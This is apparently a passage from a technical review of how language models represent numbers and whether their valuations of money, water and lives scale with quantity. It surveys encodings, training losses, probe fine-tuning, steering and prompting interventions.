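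A bias towards "yes" can produce a completely flat response regardless of how a model represents numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for clean water at every tax rate when the policy covered a single watershed, so we cannot tell from its votes how it values larger amounts. This bias does not explain the votes of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, whose support fell sharply as the tax rose.

Real preferences, such as a limited budget or a greater concern for nearby water, are a more plausible explanation for those two models' judgements. The quantity in the survey was also the area of a place, which a model may not have represented as a number. Preferences are a poor explanation for the ratings of money, because a model's settled view of how good it is to win £12 should not change when other amounts appear in the same prompt.

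Moral judgements can also distort a valuation. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) asked models to rate the economic value of objects in sentences about good and bad deeds. In one sentence, the narrator donated a kidney and the nurse wore a watch. The watch was a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another, but neither version stated the price. The table shows how strongly the models' ratings correlated with the real price and with the morality of the deed, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

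| Model | Correlation with price | Correlation with morality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.78 | 0.28 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the economic ratings followed the morality of the deed far more closely than the price of the object. Cho and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several open models that separates good deeds from bad ones. Removing this direction had not worked reliably in their preliminary checks, but reversing the activity along it made the economic ratings more accurate. This is causal evidence that something other than reading numerals can distort valuations.

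The study did not vary the number of people who benefit, so it doesn't show that moral judgement is why valuations of lives barely rise with the number of lives. But it makes that explanation plausible. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the price people put on protecting others mostly expresses how good they think it is to protect them. If the same is true of models, the number of people protected would have little influence on the price.

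The logarithmic utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found for saving lives are a special case, because comparisons that follow Weber's law are enough to produce them. A compressed number code could therefore explain the shape of the curves without causing the model to undervalue large numbers of lives.

### Codes and judgements in different models

Most research on number codes has used small open models, because it requires access to their internal activity, while most research on valuations has used large closed ones. The detailed work on helices and logarithmic spacing used models of about 6 to 9 billion parameters, such as GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The water survey used models from Anthropic and OpenAI whose internal activity outside researchers can't examine. There are exceptions. Wu and colleagues found neurons that track size in open models of up to 72 billion parameters,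 and Gurnee and colleagues traced character counts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but neither study asked the models to value anything.

The tests used different conditions as well as different models. In most studies of number codes, the model answered immediately, but in the water survey the models could reason in writing before they voted. A model that writes "25 times larger" and then works out a price can use the digits in its own text, however its internal scale is spaced.

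Researchers could examine both the number codes and the judgements in Llama 3.1 70B, for example. It was among the models that gave flat ratings to single amounts of money, and Sobotka and colleagues have already read and steered its activity while it played games. Nobody has yet traced an amount of money through this model to the rating it gives.

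## Interventions on number codes, prompts and training

If a poor number code made valuations rise too little with quantity, a better code should make them more proportional. Researchers have built better codes, but they tested them on arithmetic and comparisons. The studies that measured value judgements changed other things, such as the prompt's layout, the amount of written reasoning or the model's training in mathematics.

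| What researchers changed | Where the change acts | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Number encoding | The vector with which a number enters the network | Arithmetic and comparison |
| Training penalty for wrong digits | The model's parameters | Prediction of numbers |
| Fine-tuning with a probe's objective | The model's parameters | Comparison |
| Steering along a fitted curve | Activity at one layer during an answer | Arithmetic with dates, letters and ages |
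| Written reasoning | The text before the answer | Value judgements and choices between gambles |
| Several amounts in one prompt | The text the model reads | Value judgements |

### Embeddings built from waves

The researchers who first described Fourier features in pretrained models went on to design an embedding from them. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, turn every number in a text into a single token, however long it is. To that token's vector they add one cosine and one sine for each digit, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 1,450 the values are:

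| Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 162° | −0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 1,450 | 52.2° | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Each circle adds one digit to those given by the circles with shorter periods. For 1,450, the first circle gives the final 0, the second shows that the number ends in 50, and the fourth completes the number. For 145,000, the same four angles appear on the circles with periods from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so multiplying a number by 100 moves its pattern two circles along.

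To write a number, the model first outputs the number token. For each digit of the number, a separate step then compares two entries of the final vector with ten points on a circle, which represent the digits 0 to 9, and picks the best match. The model therefore produces all the digits at once. In Zhou and colleagues' example, 12345.6789 takes ten tokens in Llama 2, five in Llama 3.2 and one with FoNE.

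They trained transformers from random initial weights on arithmetic, with each of four encodings:

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

On additions of six-digit decimals, FoNE reached 99 per cent accuracy with 6,400 training examples, whereas the ordinary encodings needed 409,600. A FoNE model with 38 million parameters did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication than a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion.

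When Zhou and colleagues replaced FoNE's base period of 10 with 5, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.5 per cent, because 2 and 7 are then encoded as the same point. Adding periods based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference. Storing the digits as plain values, so that 567 became 5, 6 and 7, gave 99.3 per cent accuracy after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six. Transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which makes 888 and 999 almost identical when the digits are stored this way.

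FoNE also did better on the task closest to a judgement, in which the model classified three integers according to a linear equation. But a fixed rule determines the right answer in that task. Zhou and colleagues left the use of FoNE in existing language models to later work, so their results don't show whether it would change a recommended price.

FoNE has no separate entry for size, but Barman and colleagues included one in the number features they used to test addition. Their encoder combines waves with the output of a small network that receives log₁₀(n + 1), which is about 3.16 for 1,450 and 5.16 for 145,000. A later layer could use this signal to judge size, but the logarithm compresses large differences, so the signal alone would not make a price proportional to n.

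### Encodings for size and for multiplication

The encoding xVal, which Golkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, is almost a pure magnitude code because it multiplies one learned vector by the number itself. Transformers rescale their vectors, so the numbers first have to be scaled to fit between −5 and 5. If 1,000,000 becomes 5, then 1,450 becomes 0.00725 and 1,451 becomes 0.007255. Differences this small explain xVal's failure at exact arithmetic, but estimating a rough price would need much less precision.

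Valuing a benefit at a fixed rate per person requires multiplication, which is harder than addition when numbers are encoded as waves. A network can add two numbers by adding their angles, but *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is no simple shortcut for multiplication. The network has to recover the digits, multiply them in pairs, carry, and convert the result back into angles.

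Kreitner and colleagues also tried applying the waves to the logarithm of the number. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, multiplication becomes as easy as addition was before, but addition becomes hard. They tried giving a model both codes and letting it choose between them, but this failed. A valuation can require both operations, for example multiplying to price the benefit to each of several groups and then adding up the prices.

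Their own encoding, BitTokens, uses the format in which computers store decimals:

n = significand × 2^exponent

1,450 = 1.416 × 2^10

145,000 = 1.106 × 2^17

Each of the 64 bits in this format becomes one entry in the number's vector, and other entries hold the bits of 1/n to help with division. The exponent is a coarse logarithmic scale that rises by one each time the number doubles, and the significand gives the number's linear position between one power of two and the next. A network can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their significands.

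The researchers trained small models on web text and number tasks together, using numbers up to 10^15 with up to 15 significant digits. BitTokens made the models nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, probably because these numbers were much longer than those in its own tests. xVal did badly on every task. Ordinary digit tokens were better than all the single-token methods at calculating averages. A model that writes one digit at a time runs several times per number, so it can work towards the answer in steps.

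A better encoding could do little to improve how models compare numbers. Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, and almost all of them already compared and sorted ordinary numerals perfectly. The models did poorly at long multiplication and division unless they wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning for a single calculation. A calculation with a price of $100 for each of 1,450 people is much easier than those.

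### Penalties that depend on numerical distance

A different approach keeps the ordinary tokens and changes the training objective. The standard objective depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the correct digit is 5, the model gets the same penalty whether it puts the remaining probability on 4 or on 9.

Number-token losses add a second penalty that depends on distance. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions, which come from work by Zausinger and colleagues. One squares the difference between the correct digit and the average of the model's predictions:

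(correct digit − Σ p(j) × j)²

where p(j) is the probability of digit j. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance between the predicted digits and the correct one. When the correct digit is 5, they give:

| Prediction | Squared difference | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 6, equally likely | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 9, equally likely | 0 | 4 |
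| 9 for certain | 16 | 4 |

When the correct answer is 5, the squared version gives no penalty to a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 9, because their average is 5. The Wasserstein version avoids this fault.

*Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) changes the training target instead. If the correct digit is 5, the target distribution gives some probability to other digits, with more for 4 than for 2. Training moves the model towards both this distribution and the correct digit. *DEL* (2026) identifies this treatment of distance as the main difference from number-token losses. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) uses every token that can be read as a number, so it can also cover multi-digit tokens.

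A penalty applied to each digit separately still doesn't account for place value. With one token per digit, writing 2,450 instead of 1,450 gets the same penalty as writing 1,451, because both answers have one digit that is off by one.

A more basic difficulty is that all these losses need a correct answer. If the figures in the training text are people's flat valuations, training the model to match them more closely would make it reproduce the flatness more exactly. To correct this, the training answers would already have to be proportional, as with the simulated citizens' assembly.

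### Fine-tuning with a probe's objective

Yuchi and colleagues tried to improve a model's answers by improving the internal activity that produces them. They asked it questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one number always in scientific notation.

They first used probes to measure what seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters encoded. In Mistral-7B, the median error in reading a number's size was 2.3 per cent on these questions, so 1,450 would be read as about 1,417 or 1,483. In scientific papers the median error was 19 per cent, so 1,450 would be read as about 1,220 or 1,730. A second kind of probe used the activity at the end of the question to classify which number was larger.

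They then fine-tuned each model on 8,000 of the questions, with and without an additional term:

total loss = language loss + 0.02 × loss of the comparison probe

The probe read a layer nine-tenths of the way through the network. Training also adjusted the earlier layers to make the probe more accurate. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 1,600 new questions.

| Model | Probe on original model | Original answers | After ordinary fine-tuning | With probe objective |
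|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

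Larger models did much better on the questions. GPT-4.1 got 94 per cent right with no fine-tuning. Worked examples in the prompt helped all the models, but even with five examples the small ones scored close to chance when the two numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The probe objective added 3.2 percentage points on average, which removed 38 per cent of the remaining errors. The gain was large in three models, but the changes in the two Llama models were small enough to be due to chance. Adding a penalty for errors in the estimated size of each number did not help. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that those estimates were already accurate enough on these questions, and that the penalty might help more on real scientific text.

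The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge of numbers leads to better answers. The results fit this, but a simpler explanation is that the model may be benefiting from a second training signal for the same task, because the added probe learns which of the two numbers is larger and the model has to answer the same question. The researchers did not change the activity of the finished models to see whether their answers depended on it.

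The method is also far from making judgements proportional, because it rewards a model for identifying which number is larger, not how much larger it is. A closer test would train the probe on the ratio of the two numbers, give the model no training on prices, and then measure whether the prices it gives respond more to quantity.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Ordinary steering moves a model's activity in a straight line. If the activity for different numbers lies on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through states the model does not normally enter. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, keep the activity on the curve instead.

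They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is five years older. They averaged the activity at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activity with each of 50 points in turn, taken either along this curve or along a straight line between the same two ends.

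Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line it jumped between values that were not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more probable than any of them. The researchers measured how far the resulting probabilities were from those the model produces without steering, where lower is more natural:

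| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activity that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. The activity they found matched the fitted curve more closely than it matched a straight line. The match was weakest for ages (R² of 0.47, against 0.24 for the straight line), the task most like a judgement of size.

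Manifold steering could test more cleanly than ordinary steering whether a model uses its number code when it sets a price. Researchers could fit a curve to the model's activity for many numbers of people, move the activity along the curve from 1,450 to 145,000 while the model advises on the water filter, and record the price at each point. If ordinary steering left the price unchanged, the reason might only be that moving the activity in a straight line had created a pattern unlike those the model normally produces. That explanation would be much weaker for manifold steering, which keeps the activity close to the curve.

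Steering that preserves natural behaviour is less promising as a remedy, because a natural output is one the model already gives without steering. If the model's prices are flat, this steering should produce flat prices too. Moving the activity from one number to another also doesn't change how the model converts people into dollars. A curve is not always necessary either, since Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers along straight directions.

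Any steering method would also need a suitable strength for each prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary steering on three small models with 150 concepts, such as emoji, warnings and a caring tone. Between 11 and 23 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering often left the concept out, strong steering made the answer incoherent, and the range between them varied widely between concepts. A system that advised on many kinds of cost would have to find that range repeatedly.

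### Written reasoning and calculation

Written reasoning changes the price models put on an inconvenience or a policy, but not in a consistent direction. When Cedro and colleagues asked six models to reason before deciding on a user's behalf, all six put a lower price on an hour's wait. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from €11.09 to €10.50. In Alexander and Kling's study, reasoning more than doubled the highest water tax that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o would accept. Neither study compares scope elasticities with and without reasoning, so these changes don't show whether reasoning makes prices more proportional to quantity.

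Ge and colleagues asked models to choose between lotteries and give only their choice, add one sentence of justification, or add a brief mathematical justification. The models' choices were usually closest to the highest expected payoff when they added the single sentence. The effect was larger in conversational models than in reasoning models, which already chose consistently.

Training in mathematical reasoning made a bigger difference. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B all followed expected payoff much more closely than the conversational versions of the same models. This is the best evidence here that training can make judgements of quantity more consistent, although a model can learn a formula for lottery choices, and there is no such formula for the value of a watershed.

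Reasoning does not reliably protect a model from irrelevant context, and the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how often models chose a premium product after cues about either pleasure or practical use. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues in any of four Qwen3 models, and significantly increased it in the 8B and 14B versions. In Raiyan's donation experiments, general step-by-step reasoning increased the preference for a named child over a larger group, but an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it.

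That instruction is a form of per-unit framing, in which the model works out a value or cost for each person. A stricter version would ask the model only what protecting one person is worth, and have a calculator multiply the answer by the number of people. The scope elasticity would then be exactly 1, however the model encodes numbers. But any error in the price for one person would carry over to the total. If a change of wording raised that price by a factor of 2.3, as reasoning raised GPT-4o's water tax, the recommended price for 145,000 people would rise from $14.5 million to over $33 million.

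A calculator helps less if the model decides when to use it. Kreitner and colleagues point out that the model still has to recognise which operation it needs and set it up correctly. In the gambling studies, older models could usually work out the expected value and still chose against it, so a calculator would not have corrected those choices.

### Side-by-side presentation

Of the prompt changes, showing several amounts together had the clearest effect on proportionality. It raised the exponent of two models' ratings of money from below 0.2 to about 0.9 or higher. An adviser asking about a single programme could therefore add reference cases. If the programme supplies water filters, for example, the adviser could include the cost and reach of several other filters.

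This may work less well in practice. Marks and Vollberg asked each model how it would feel about each amount, not what a user should pay, and they leave ratings on a user's behalf to later studies. Also, if models fit their answers to the range of amounts they are shown, the price they advise a town to pay could change with the set of reference cases. This may be less of a problem for prices, which have no upper limit, than for ratings.

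### The risk of too much proportion

An intervention that makes every price rise in proportion to quantity could make advice worse. At $100 a person, a filter that protects 145,000 people is worth $14.5 million, but a town with a $2 million budget cannot pay that. A good adviser would give the benefit and the affordable price as separate figures. A model trained only to keep its prices proportional might recommend paying the full $14.5 million, or lower its price for a smaller filter to keep the two prices proportional.

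Uncertainty can also justify a smaller response. Suppose the figure of 145,000 comes from the filter's manufacturer, and that manufacturers' claims are off by about as much as the true numbers vary. Under the assumptions used earlier for a noisy number code, the best estimate of the number of people protected has an elasticity of 0.5, so a claim a hundred times larger should raise the estimate only tenfold. A model with an elasticity of exactly 1 would raise it a hundredfold, as if the claims were accurate.

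Tests of proportionality would miss both faults. Alexander and Kling stress that passing their tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. A system that multiplied every quantity by a fixed rate would get a perfect elasticity even if the rate were absurd or the person it advised had good reasons to want something else.

Those reasons matter most when money is at risk. Take someone with $10,000 who values money by the logarithm of their total wealth, and who can accept an even chance of gaining $5,000 or losing $4,000. The bet gains $500 on average, so a model that treats money proportionally would accept it. For this person, though, it is as bad as a certain loss of about $513:

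√(15,000 × 6,000) ≈ 9,487

Marks and Vollberg describe this as a dilemma for developers. An agent that maximises the average payoff will make bets its users find unacceptable, but following each user's preferences will lower the average payoff. Developers already face this choice in practice, because the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them.
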